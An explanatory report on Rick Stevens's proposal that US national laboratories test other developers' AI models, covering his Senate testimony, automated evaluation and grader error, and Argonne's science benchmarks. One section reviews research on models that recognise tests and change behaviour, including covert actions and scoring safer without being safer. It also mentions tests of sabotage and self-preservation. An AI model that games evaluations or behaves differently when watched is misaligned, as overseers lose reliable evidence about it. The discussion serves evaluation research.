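# Rick Stevens on AI Safety Evaluation and the National Laboratories as Model Testers

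## What has Rick Stevens said about testing AI models?

Rick Stevens is a computer scientist who leads computing research at Argonne National Laboratory. Since 2023 he has argued that the US Department of Energy (DOE), which owns Argonne and 16 other national laboratories, should develop methods for assessing AI models built by others, and that regulators could then use those methods. He explained the idea most fully in written testimony to a Senate committee in September 2023, where it takes up about a paragraph of a much larger request for a national AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

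### Stevens, the laboratories and some terms

Stevens has worked at Argonne National Laboratory since 1982. According to the laboratory's biography, *Rick Stevens*, he is its Associate Laboratory Director for Computing, Environment and Life Sciences and a professor of computer science at the University of Chicago. Stevens (2024), in *ANL History and the Big Picture AI Landscape*, put Argonne's budget at $1.3 billion and its staff at 3,900. His field is high-performance computing, the building and use of supercomputers, which he has applied to problems such as cancer and infectious disease. His AI safety proposal reflects this background, treating the testing of models largely as a problem of computing capacity.

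DOE does more than energy work. Its predecessor was the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that the government set up as the Second World War was ending. Turk (2023), in *Testimony of Deputy Secretary David Turk*, described the commission's dual mission of open and classified research. DOE inherited both. Its laboratories run some of the world's fastest supercomputers for open science, while its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) looks after nuclear weapons and works to prevent their spread. The NNSA also uses its own classified computers to maintain the nuclear stockpile, according to a 2024 bill in ETO AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act*.

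Contractors, often universities, run most of the laboratories for the government, so the scientists there are not civil servants in the ordinary sense, and Stevens's opinions are not automatically DOE's. The distinction matters because Stevens, his co-authors and senior DOE officials have all spoken about AI risk in similar language.

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. For example, a tester might ask a chatbot a few hundred questions about dangerous pathogens and record how much useful help it gives. In *red-teaming*, people try to make a model produce harmful output to find its weaknesses. *Alignment* means making a model reliably act in line with human values and intentions. Evaluation only measures a model, so a good test can reveal that the model is dangerous without giving anyone a way to align it.

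### The town halls and the six-laboratory report

Before his proposal, Stevens and colleagues at the other laboratories organised seven "town halls" on AI over four years. These meetings had a different purpose, which was to discuss how AI might speed up research, energy technology and national security work over the following decade. They drew more than 1,300 scientists and engineers from all 17 laboratories, over 30 universities and dozens of companies. The first round, in 2019, led to a report on possible applications. The second, in 2022, led to another in May 2023, by which time ChatGPT had reached 100 million users.

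Carter, Feddema and colleagues wrote the second report, *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security*, as a committee of six, one from each of six laboratories. Stevens represented Argonne, but no particular sentence can be credited to him. In the executive summary, the committee argued that public chatbots had exposed a pressing need to understand the "emergent" capabilities of language models (abilities that nobody trained them to have) and their risks to society. The committee called for scientific grounding in bias, transparency, data security and validation, which means checking that a model's output is accurate. It also claimed that DOE's computers and staff gave the department a responsibility, as well as an opportunity, to lead the country on such problems.

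That stops short of proposing to test other people's models, and the executive summary doesn't propose it either. The committee's interest in *assurance*, the evidence and methods that justify trusting a system for a stated use, seems to have begun with DOE's own use of AI. In *AI for Science, Energy and Security*, a set of slides from October 2023, Stevens, Carter and colleagues concluded that more research was necessary to give DOE "trusted, assured AI models" for its own missions. A laboratory that wants AI to help control a fusion reactor, for example, needs to know whether the AI works. The slides also list ten risks, from deepfakes and market manipulation to nuclear proliferation and novel biological agents, and conclude that the country needs DOE's capability in trustworthy AI "for broader reasons" than DOE's missions.

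### The Senate hearing of September 2023

Stevens went further when he testified under his own name before the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources on 7 September 2023. The committee, chaired by Joe Manchin, was holding a hearing on AI and DOE's role in American competitiveness. The other witnesses were David Turk, then Deputy Secretary of Energy; Anna Puglisi, a specialist on Chinese technology policy at Georgetown University; and Andrew Wheeler of the computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise.

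Most of the eight-page written *Testimony of Rick Stevens* (2023) is about what AI could do for science. Its main request was for a DOE initiative to build the world's most powerful AI systems for science, energy and national security, with "similar scale and investment as the Manhattan Project". The initiative would bring together DOE's science offices, the NNSA and the applied energy programmes, set up a network of research clusters with universities and companies, pool the laboratories' data, and pay for new hardware. Stevens pointed out that leading AI groups already had about 1,000 people working on a small number of models.

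Stevens explained why the government should not simply buy commercial AI. He said researchers should use commercial systems wherever they are the best tool, but that such systems would never train deeply on DOE's scientific data, that their makers did not offer the reliability critical work demands, and that some work had to happen in secure facilities. His example of such sensitive work was "understanding the risks posed by third-party models", meaning models from outside developers.

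Stevens wrote that DOE, as a "trusted neutral party", could play a major role in developing a science of AI risk management, especially in assessing third-party models with methods that are as automated as possible. Under his proposal, DOE would work with other agencies to develop techniques for assessing risk and "fitness for purpose", which is whether a model suits a given job. Regulators could then use those techniques. He did not ask for DOE to become a regulator, or for any power to block a model's release.

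Stevens was concerned about misuse. He wrote that most AI efforts had been visible until then, and scientists soon heard about new models, but that some developers would work in secret in future. A small group, also working in secret, could use sufficiently powerful AI tools to develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. Stevens did not separate two dangers here that call for different responses. An outside laboratory cannot test a model that the group has built in secret, but it can test a model that anyone can obtain and find out beforehand how much help it would give such a group.

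Stevens's spoken testimony had a slightly different balance. According to Rev's transcript, *Senate Committee Hearing on AI and U.S. Competitiveness*, he spent almost all of his opening statement describing opportunities, and suggested that the country commit to building what some might call an artificial general intelligence, or even a "super-intelligence", for science. He mentioned risk in one sentence near the end. He turned to testing only when Manchin asked what the laboratories could do about biological weapons. An exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had alarmed the senator. Students without scientific training had spent an hour with chatbots, which gave them four candidate pandemic pathogens and advice on obtaining them.

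Stevens answered that two problems needed solving. The first was assessing the risks of current models at scale, since there were too many for people to check by hand. The second was alignment, which he called a fundamental research task that no company, laboratory or university yet knew how to do. When Manchin asked how anyone could put the cat back in the box, Stevens replied, "I don't think we can put it back in the box." He said that within a few years everybody would carry a very powerful AI assistant in their pocket, and that some uses would be harmful. The task, he said, was to reduce that harm, detect it when it happened, and mitigate it by law or technical means "before something dramatically bad happens". He thought this belonged on the technical agenda of the laboratories and the whole federal government.

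Stevens took the spread of powerful AI as given and treated testing as a way to live with it. Puglisi was more cautious about the biological example. She told the committee that many steps lie between having a genetic sequence and having something that can do large-scale damage, and that her centre was studying them. The case for testing still stands, but her point affects what a useful test would measure, because a chatbot that can name a pathogen may still be little help with the laboratory work.

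Stevens also told Senator Maria Cantwell that staff from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had joined working groups the laboratories had set up on risk assessment for large models. NIST publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that Stevens said relies largely on human evaluators. He said he felt "quite positive" about the partnership, but gave the senators no budget or timetable for it.

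Senator Angus King asked Stevens whether Congress could require platforms to label AI-generated material. Stevens thought that approach was flawed because there would eventually be hundreds or thousands of AI generators, many of them open models from abroad whose developers would not have to follow US law. He preferred to authenticate real recordings at their source. Foreign models pose a similar problem for a testing regime, although a laboratory can download an open model and examine it without the developer's cooperation.

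Turk, not Stevens, offered on the Department's behalf to develop methods for "assessing and red-teaming AI models", and argued that companies cannot know every relevant threat because much of the information is secret. Stevens did not mention red-teaming at the hearing. Nextgov's *Energy officials say their agency can lead the federal approach* (2023) made this distinction less clear by reporting both men's remarks under one headline. Turk also repeated, almost word for word, the six-laboratory committee's sentence about emergent capabilities and risks to society.

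### The FASST talks of 2024

At the hearing, Turk also called the Department's plan Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST). Stevens's written testimony describes a very similar initiative without naming it. DOE announced FASST at a Washington technology fair on 8 May 2024, and over the following weeks Stevens presented it to technical audiences.

Stevens's slides of 29 May, *Frontier AI for Science, Security and Technology* (2024), show most clearly where testing stood in the plan. He gave five reasons for DOE to lead in AI. The third was that a government that wants to regulate AI needs deep expertise independent of the industry, which DOE could supply. The fourth was that powerful AI in the hands of "bad actors" creates a new kind of asymmetric threat, which lets a weak party do great damage to a strong one. Both points had appeared in the testimony.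 He also observed in the slides, in what reads like a complaint, that the government had so far concentrated on mitigating AI's risks when it could have been investing in non-commercial AI of its own.

FASST's yearly deliverables from 2026 to 2030 cover data, models, computing and partnerships, but include no tests of other developers' models. The program would prepare 1,000 trillion tokens of data (tokens are the fragments of text or other material from which a model learns), compared with about 15 trillion for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model. It would train about ten frontier models (those among the most capable in existence) a year and need some 2,000 full-time staff. Stevens projected that by fiscal year 2030 it would have 12 AI hubs, 12 up-to-date scientific models, 60 applications and 20,000 active users.

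Stevens prepared more slides on risk, which come near the end. They repeat the ten risks from the joint 2023 presentation and include a warning that the danger could change quickly, because researchers were finding ways to get the same capability from smaller models that cost less to train. If so, more people will be able to build a dangerous model, including the small, secretive group described in the Senate testimony. But the slides are labeled "Risk Discussion Backup", so Stevens may never have shown them.

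When Stevens spoke about trust in spring 2024, he tended to mean whether scientists could rely on AI's answers. The ISC (2024) conference programme lists his 13 May talk in a session on trustworthy AI for science. AIwire's *The Future of AI in Science* (2024) reported that he had asked GPT-4 to write a program that solves the drift-diffusion equations, which describe how charge moves through a semiconductor. The program ran and produced answers. He then asked the audience who could check them, and how many people it would take. In an interview the next month, AIwire's *Argonne's Rick Stevens on Energy, AI, and a New Kind of Science* (2024), he added that "humans also sometimes get things wrong", and that engineers should study how complex systems already fail with people in charge. An evaluator would need different tests for the errors he discussed in these remarks than for the malice he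 discussed in his Senate testimony.

Meanwhile, Manchin and Senator Lisa Murkowski, who had also questioned the witnesses in 2023, advanced the request by introducing a Department of Energy AI Act. In a September 2024 version of *Frontier AI for Science, Security and Technology*, Stevens put the act's cost at $12 billion over five years. According to a press release on FASST that Public (2024) distributed in July, FASST's capabilities would "also" give insight into AI systems at scale and promote safety and security. Those are not Stevens's words, but they give safety much the same place in the plan as his slides did.

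### The record since then

There are few recorded statements by Stevens about testing after May 2024. He gave two talks at a computing forum at Argonne that September, and AIwire's *Argonne's HPC/AI User Forum Wrap Up* reported his remarks about competition with China, his own use of AI for nearly all his coding, and an international consortium to build very large scientific models. The article contains nothing about assessing other developers' systems.

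DOE's main AI programme is now the Genesis Mission, which began in late 2025. The Department of Energy's web page *Artificial Intelligence* (2024, since updated) describes it as a single system combining the laboratories' supercomputers, data and AI. Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026) reported in November that the mission's head, Darío Gil, was promoting an "Internet of Science" and denying that his office had diverted research money to the programme. Stevens spoke in support of the mission in an undated interview, summarised in GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside DOE's Genesis Mission to Power AI-Driven Science*. He again invoked the Manhattan Project, this time to convey the mission's urgency, and described Argonne's work on imaging and physics data. The summary does not mention testing models, and no other published talk or interview from 2025 or 2026 has been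 found in which Stevens returns to the proposal.

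## How would supercomputers and AI systems test other AI models?

Stevens's main argument for automation was the number of models. He told the senators that more than 100 large language models were circulating in China and more than 1,000 in the United States. He argued that the human evaluators NIST's framework relied on could not keep up with that many, so the laboratories would have to use their supercomputers and other AI systems to assess the models. In Rev's transcript, he says the goal is to be able to "say this model is safe, it doesn't know how to build a pandemic", or to say that it won't help students do something risky.

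Stevens gave no source for the counts. He did not explain, at the hearing or in his written testimony, what questions the tests would include, who would write them, or what score would make a model safe. His written testimony gives another reason to doubt that people could do the work by hand. He wrote that developers often spent many months after training refining a model, evaluating it and improving its safety. An outside laboratory could not repeat that effort for a thousand models.

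A tester might not have to evaluate every model in full, because many models in circulation are small or are adapted from a few well-known ones. It could start with the most capable. Adapted versions still need some checking, because anyone who adapts an open model can also remove its refusals. At the hearing, Senator Catherine Cortez Masto said red-teaming by people, such as a weekend competition in Las Vegas that August, was just as important as automated testing and should continue.

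### How an automated evaluation runs

Others have since worked out much of the procedure that Stevens left open. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a useful guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside testers on behalf of government bodies from the European Union and nine countries, including the US. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) gives draft guidance on running benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) by machine. It warns that such tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives", but describes them as useful to testers who are short of time, expertise or money.

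Testers start by defining the hazard. The network advises them to decide why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure before they choose any questions. This matters because Stevens's remark about safety contains two standards, that a model won't help students cause a pandemic and that it doesn't know how. A model that knows how but refuses to explain would meet only the first. To tell whether a model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it, a tester has to run it with its safeguards off as well as on.

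Testers also need questions. Public benchmarks are cheap, but a model may have seen the answers in training, so it is better to keep some questions private. AI can also write the tests. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) released a tool that generates tests from a researcher's description of a behaviour. One AI agent interprets the description, and another invents scenarios that might bring out the behaviour. A third acts out each scenario with the model under test, playing the user and any software tools, and a fourth scores the transcript. Gupta and colleagues used the tool to build tests of four behaviours, including sabotage and self-preservation, and ran them on 16 models, all within a few days.

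Stevens had something close to this in mind, but Bloom measures how a model tends to behave, and hazardous knowledge is harder to test this way. Unless an expert has written down what a correct answer would contain, a grader may not be able to tell a working laboratory procedure from plausible nonsense.

When testers collect the answers, they have to get the model's best performance. The network calls this capability elicitation, and it mostly means trying different instructions and settings until the model stops misunderstanding the task. Testers should tune these on one part of the question set, typically 70–80%, and report results only from the questions they held back. They should also ask each question several times, because the model's answers can vary.

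A simple program can mark multiple-choice answers. Longer answers need an automated grader, an AI system that scores each one against written criteria. Experts mark a sample of the same answers so testers can check how often the grader agrees with them. Gupta and colleagues hand-scored 40 transcripts and compared 11 graders. The best grader's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and the second-best grader's had a correlation of 0.75. A correlation of 1 would mean that the grader and the humans ranked the transcripts in the same order. The sample was small, and the team had refined its instructions partly by studying these two graders' mistakes.

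Finally, the testers report a result with its margin of error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that an imperfect grader biases the raw score, and that grading more answers doesn't remove the bias. The testers can use the expert-marked sample to estimate how often the grader errs in each direction, then correct the score and calculate a confidence interval. In separate work with 22 frontier models and three benchmarks, NIST showed that better statistical models can often estimate this uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

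### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how much expert time automation could save at the scale Stevens described. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,100 models and collects 5,000 answers from each, or 5.5 million in all. If experts spent five minutes reading each answer, they would need about 229 person-years.

Suppose also that 1 in 1,000 answers is hazardous, and that the grader catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

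| | Hazardous | Not hazardous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,225 | 109,890 | 115,115 |
| Not flagged | 275 | 5,384,610 | 5,384,885 |
| Total | 5,500 | 5,494,500 | 5,500,000 |

Experts could read the flagged answers in just under five person-years, a huge saving that supports Stevens's basic point. But only about 4.5% of the flagged answers are hazardous, because there are so many harmless answers that even a 2% error rate produces far more false flags than correct ones. The raw flags are therefore not a publishable measure of danger.

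The 275 missed answers are more troubling. They make up about 1 in 19,600 of the unflagged answers, so an expert who spot-checked 1,000 of those at random would probably find none.

Correcting for the grader's errors requires a precise estimate of its false-flag rate. If *h* is the true share of hazardous answers, the grader flags a share equal to 0.95*h* + 0.02(1 − *h*). Here it flags 2.093%, so *h* = 0.1%, which is correct. But if the experts had estimated the false-flag rate from their sample as 2.1% instead of 2%, the same equation would give a hazard rate below zero. To estimate the false-flag rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, the experts would have to mark about 75,000 harmless answers.

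For plain questions and answers, expert time is scarcer than computing. If each answer runs to 1,000 tokens and the models average 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), generating all 5.5 million answers takes roughly 10²¹ arithmetic operations. An exascale supercomputer, which performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, could do that in a few hours even at a tenth of its full speed. Long tasks with many attempts would need far more computing.

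### How often graders are wrong

The error rates in the worked example are optimistic. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts checked 270 answers that an automated grader had already marked. The grader had missed 26 harmful answers and flagged 10 safe ones. The paper's figures for these errors, 9.6% and 3.7%, are shares of all 270 answers. Its other figures imply that about 195 of the answers were harmful and 75 were safe, so the grader got about 13% of each group wrong. At those rates, the worked example would produce more than 730,000 false flags, and only about 1 in 155 flagged answers would be hazardous.

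Graders can do much worse on difficult material. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people label 6,642 answers to harmful requests, all flagged as harmful by one automated grader. The people judged only 1,437 of them, or 22%, to be harmful. Four other graders did little better on average than a coin flip on these answers. This was a hard test because the sample left out the easy refusals that the first grader had passed as safe, but a laboratory would need a second opinion on precisely the flagged answers. The labellers also judged whether a model had tried to comply, not whether its instructions would work, so even the 22% overstates the practical danger.

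Giving the grader a better definition of harm may not fix this. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) changed the definition for 13 graders and found that they mostly kept applying the idea of "unsafe" they had learned in training. That is a problem for specialised work, where a biologist might want to flag a routine-sounding tip because it removes a real obstacle, while a grader trained on ordinary chatbot safety lets it through. New facts did help the graders. Explaining recent slang and events in a set of 194 prompts raised a combined measure of accuracy by about 10%. So a grader could probably use a briefing on a new threat, provided the briefing didn't rely on a different definition of harm.

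A single grader may also misread some of the 1,100 models more than others, because models write differently. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, showed that applying one set of error rates to several models can make the worse model appear better, with high apparent confidence. Suppose two models from the worked example have the same hazard rate, but the grader wrongly flags 2% of the first model's harmless answers and 3% of the second's. A laboratory that used the 2% figure for both would conclude that the second model was about 12 times as hazardous. The remedy is a separate expert-marked sample for each model, or at least for each family of similar models, but marking these samples reduces the time that automation saves.

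### What a clean result means

Even a perfect grader that finds no hazardous answers among a model's 5,000 can't show that the true rate is zero. By a standard statistical rule, the rate could still be as high as about 3 in 5,000, at 95% confidence. That limit covers only questions like the ones in the test, so it doesn't apply to someone who asks in a different way or keeps trying for a week.

Test results also depend on which AI system does the testing. Gupta and colleagues gave some models odd habits and had different AI agents try to bring them out. One habit was growing peppier as a conversation went on. Most of the agents found a gap of about six points, on a ten-point scale, between the altered model and the normal one. When GPT-5 ran the conversations, the gap was one point. A laboratory that had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the habit was barely there.

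Testers should therefore treat positive and negative results differently. One answer that experts confirm is both dangerous and correct is enough to show that a model can give dangerous information. Thousands of harmless answers only make a dangerous ability less likely, and how much less depends on how hard the testers tried to find one.

The National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025), which covers AI models for DOE's own scientific work, such as reactor modelling, sets a more realistic standard. It ties assurance to a specific task and to criteria that the testers declare in advance, and it rejects treating validation as pass or fail. DOE should use a model only in the conditions that the evidence covers. By that standard, a laboratory could report that a model with its safeguards off was no more helpful than a web search on a stated set of questions,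 but not that the model was safe. Stevens used the word "safe" when answering a senator on the spot. The phrase in his written testimony, "fitness for purpose", is closer to what a test can establish.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may not treat a tester like any other user, though all of these tests assume that it does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews research in which frontier models, when asked whether a transcript came from a test or from real use, answered correctly well above chance.

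Studies disagree about whether awareness of being tested changes what models do. Schoen and colleagues (2025) edited models' written reasoning to add or remove remarks about being in a test, and this changed how often the models took covert actions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) concludes from such results that when training appears to make a model less deceptive, part of the gain may come from the model noticing the test. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) made similar edits with open-weight models but found small effects at most on their benchmark answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, argues that the term "test awareness" covers several different things, and that safety claims can mislead unless testers specify which one they measured. That may explain some of the disagreement.

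Reading a model's reasoning for signs of suspicion is of limited help. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on documents about how evaluations work. The models then scored as safer on benchmarks without ever mentioning a test. Stevens plans to share assessment methods with regulators, and if detailed descriptions of the tests became public, later models might learn from them and score better without being any safer.

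When a test is recognizable as a test, a low score is weaker evidence about a model's knowledge than a high score, though none of this proves that models are hiding knowledge of dangerous biology.

### From a dangerous answer to actual harm

Puglisi objected at the hearing that a lot of biology lies between a genetic sequence and large-scale damage. If she is right, even a test with perfect questions and perfect grading could overstate the danger, because it would measure what a model writes and not what a person can do with it.

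The best public evidence on this comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. All could use the internet, but only one group of 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had no AI. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were trying to make a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to choose, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

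The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, but that difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. AI users also tended to get further through the procedures even when they didn't finish. But the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

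The findings of Hong and colleagues support Puglisi. The researchers note that leading models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, yet access to the models did not significantly help novices finish the work. A laboratory that scored only the models' answers would have expected a bigger effect.

The trial's negative result also leaves a lot open. So few people finished that, if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. When the team pooled all the tasks after the fact, it estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would have made real work harder. But they were novices with only four hours of training in how to use AI, and they used models that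 have since been replaced. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and a trained biologist with a 2026 model could do very differently.

Trials like this measure something much closer to the harm that worried Manchin, but they take a lot of participants' time. This one was scheduled to take nearly 24,000 hours, about 12 person-years, to test one group of models on one kind of task. Nobody could repeat it for 1,100 models, so a laboratory would have to use automated tests to decide which few models to test this way.

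## What research did Stevens say trustworthy AI needs, and what has Argonne done?

Stevens described two problems to the senators. The first was testing at scale, and the second was alignment, which he said nobody yet knew how to do. In Rev's transcript, he asks for models that are "reliable in aligning with human values". Reliability is the harder part, because a model trained to refuse a dangerous request can still answer it when it is reworded.

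Stevens covered research on trustworthy AI in one paragraph of his written testimony. He asked for mathematical methods, software, datasets and testing protocols that would make models fair, reliable and interpretable, meaning people can find out why a model gave a particular answer. Designers would plan for human oversight from the start. The programme would also pay for fundamental research on avoiding harmful behaviour in future, more advanced systems. Stevens didn't say which methods looked promising or how much of the budget this work should get.

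The same programme's primary research goal was AI that would "push beyond human reasoning and learning capabilities". So Stevens was proposing to build systems that outdo people when, by his own account, nobody could reliably align weaker ones. He made alignment one of the programme's tasks, not a condition for starting it, and didn't discuss what the laboratories should do if they achieved those capabilities before they could align the systems.

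### Trusting a model and preventing its misuse

Stevens also wanted reliable models because DOE hopes to use AI in scientific analysis and in running life-critical systems. He wrote that such work needs accurate predictions, known training data and outputs that people can check at scale. Scientists would also want the results to be reproducible and consistent with the laws of physics.

None of this prevents misuse, because a chemistry model that always gives the correct synthesis is as useful to a poisoner as to an honest chemist. *SciTrust 2.0* (2025), a framework for testing scientific models, includes a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. OpenAI's o4-mini correctly answered about 87% of the biosecurity questions, 72% of the chemical questions and 80% of the cybersecurity questions. Two specialised science models, Darwin 1.5 and FORGE, had the lowest scores, which *SciTrust 2.0*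 treats as a sign of lower potential for misuse. That may be right, but a model can also score badly because it knows little science. Such a model hasn't been made safe, and few scientists would want to use it.

One test can serve both purposes when it measures consistency. A scientist wants the same answer however she phrases a question, and a safety tester wants a refusal to hold up in the same way. Madireddy (2025), in *Language Model Evaluation and Safety for Scientific Tasks*, explained a related measure called semantic entropy. The tester asks a model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates

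*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. If ten answers all agree, *H* is 0. If eight agree and the other two each differ, it is about 0.64, and if the ten split into five pairs, it is about 1.61. A high value is a warning that the model is unsure. A low value is less informative, because a model that makes the same mistake ten times also scores 0, as does one that gives the same working recipe for a toxin ten times.

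The two goals can also conflict. According to one of Madireddy's slides, after models are trained on human feedback, a standard alignment method, their confidence becomes less well calibrated, meaning it is a poorer guide to how often they are right. Training that makes a model better behaved could therefore make it harder for a scientist to know when to believe it.

Good test scores don't prove that a model is trustworthy either. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) presents a 250-question benchmark on inertial confinement fusion, in which a rapid squeeze makes a small pellet of fuel fuse. The researchers' specialised model, Prospero, scored 10.7 percentage points higher than the general model they built it from, and improved on every type of question. They still concluded that the gain did not establish scientific reliability. Models that gave useful help also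 made serious reasoning errors, and it took an expert to tell the errors from the useful help.

### The Trillion Parameter Consortium

Stevens helped to found the Trillion Parameter Consortium, an international group of laboratories, universities and companies that build large AI models for science. Only the largest commercial systems of the time had around a trillion parameters. In the founding announcement from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, which runs the laboratory's supercomputers, Stevens said the partners had created the consortium to speed up such projects and develop the knowledge and tools they need. The announcement lists evaluation among the shared tasks, to measure progress on scientific work and "reliability and trust". According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Trillion Parameter Consortium*, more than 80 organisations now take part.

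*Generative AI for Science*, a set of early planning slides from the Trillion Parameter Consortium, has more detail. The slides list no author or presenter, so their contents can't be credited to Stevens. They are undated, but they mention Claude 2 and Llama 2, both released in July 2023, so they probably date from around the time of the Senate hearing or a little later. They also cite the paper about the student exercise that alarmed Manchin.

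The slides' goals for responsible AI cover both trust and safety. Models should obey the laws of physics where required, behave reproducibly, cope with noise and explain their reasoning. They should also align with human values, comply with regulations and resist attempts to extract restricted information. The slides then list questions the planners could not yet answer, including how to compare different models' behaviour and how to assess unexpected abilities.

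The planners thought evaluation and later improvements to a model might need as much as 30% more computing. They estimated that training a trillion-parameter model would take at least a month on an exascale supercomputer, so the extra computing would occupy the whole machine for about nine days. Some of that time would be spent tracking the model's progress by testing copies saved during training. In their slides, the planners called the next stage, in which developers turn a raw model into a safe and useful assistant, "the least developed part of our plan", which fits what Stevens told the Senate about alignment.

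The consortium would also need a formal process for testing its own models before release, partly because governments were likely to expect an exemplary one. The process would have given the laboratories useful practice, but no role in checking a model from OpenAI or a Chinese company.

### AuroraGPT's benchmarks

AuroraGPT is Argonne's project to build and evaluate AI models for science. It is named after Aurora, the laboratory's supercomputer, which has 63,744 graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computation in AI training. Stevens leads the project's planning. Franck Cappello leads the evaluation team, with Sandeep Madireddy, also of Argonne, and Bo Li of the University of Chicago as co-leaders. Argonne's *Evaluation and Safety* does not list Stevens as a team member.

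Stevens is, however, the last of 26 authors on the team's main paper, *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy et al., 2025). *EAIRA* sets out a method for evaluating AI models as research assistants. Its four parts are multiple-choice questions, open questions, "lab-style" experiments in which a scientist works through a real problem with several models, and "field-style" studies of many researchers at work.

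Cappello explained the motive at a consortium conference. According to AIwire's *From Trust to Scale in LLMs* (2025), he said that scientists know very well how a telescope or microscope works, but that a language model is "still a black box". He wanted researchers to be able to trust a model's results without spending a lot of time checking them. The team's own experiments show that models were far from meeting that standard.

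For the astronomy benchmark, researchers had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write 4,425 multiple-choice questions, five for each of 885 review articles. People checked 200 of them and found the quality high. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, and models tended to do worse on more recent topics. But the benchmark was soon nearly saturated, meaning the best models scored too high for it to distinguish between them. The main lesson of *EAIRA*, a set of slides from September 2025 (Cappello, 2025), is that checking questions takes longer than generating them. The team's answer is a system that writes and checks questions, and makes them harder when models improve. Cappello also wants tests to run in closed environments so that developers can't train on them.

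SciCode, a set of 80 research programming problems, was much harder. Scientists split the problems into 338 smaller ones, and a model has to solve the pieces and combine its solutions into a working program. OpenAI's o1-preview solved only 7.7% of the full problems. A computer can mark the results by running the code, so no AI grader is needed, but this doesn't work for most biology questions.

Multiple-choice tests also reward guessing, which is a weakness if the aim is trust. A model that guesses on a four-option question earns a quarter of a point on average, while one that answers "I don't know" earns nothing. Cappello, citing a paper from OpenAI, recommended scoring that rewards models for recognising their own uncertainty. Deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer would reduce the average score from blind guessing to zero.

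The team built software called STaR to run its benchmarks on supercomputers. STaR is the part of the project closest to the automated testing Stevens described to the senators, because software that can ask a model thousands of science questions can also ask it thousands about pathogens.

### Scientists at work with the models

In the lab-style experiments, by contrast, a scientist brings an unpublished problem, an AI specialist helps write the prompts, and they record and assess every answer. The team ran five of these experiments, which took more than 25 hours and 125 prompts in all. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, among others, though not every model received every prompt.

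In one experiment, David Keyes of King Abdullah University of Science and Technology asked four models to solve an equation for air flowing over a wing at close to the speed of sound. Numerical solutions to this problem can develop false oscillations. A standard remedy is upwinding, which accounts for the direction in which information travels through the flow. None of the models suggested it unprompted. For their overall approach, Claude 3 and Llama 3 earned a C, GPT-4o a D and GPT-3.5 an F. When the researchers told Llama 3 and GPT-4o to write code using upwinding, Llama 3 got a C and GPT-4o an E.

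The models did better on a problem in quantum entanglement. OpenAI's o1 understood the question, and GPT-4o found relevant papers that the scientist hadn't known about. But o1 got stuck when it had to propose a research direction, and the scientist had to suggest one.

A third experiment concerned how hot an environment could be and still support life. One of OpenAI's systems proposed a hybrid organism with an inorganic shell, which might survive temperatures that would destroy ordinary cell membranes. Cappello noted that judging the idea would take both a chemist and a biologist. A safety tester would have the same difficulty judging a novel suggestion for a weapon.

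Cappello called these experiments the best way to find out how useful models are to science. He acknowledged that they don't scale and that the team would have to repeat them as models improve. Because one scientist grades each problem, the experiments are closer to case studies than to a ranking of the models.

The field-style work is larger in scale but gives up some of that depth. On 28 February 2025, about 1,500 scientists at nine national laboratories spent a day testing AI models on problems of their own choosing, from battery design to dark-matter experiments. They brought more than 2,800 problems and produced more than 15,000 assessed answers. Argonne contributed 720 problems and 2,500 prompts. The team then had an AI grader score the answers from 1 to 5 for various skills.

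The scores changed little when the team replaced the grader, GPT-4o, with o1. This is somewhat reassuring, but both models come from OpenAI and could make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that either is right about a problem in particle physics. The volunteers may also have differed from their colleagues, for instance by being keener on AI. The event's main value is probably its record of the questions scientists actually ask, which would have been hard for benchmark writers to invent.

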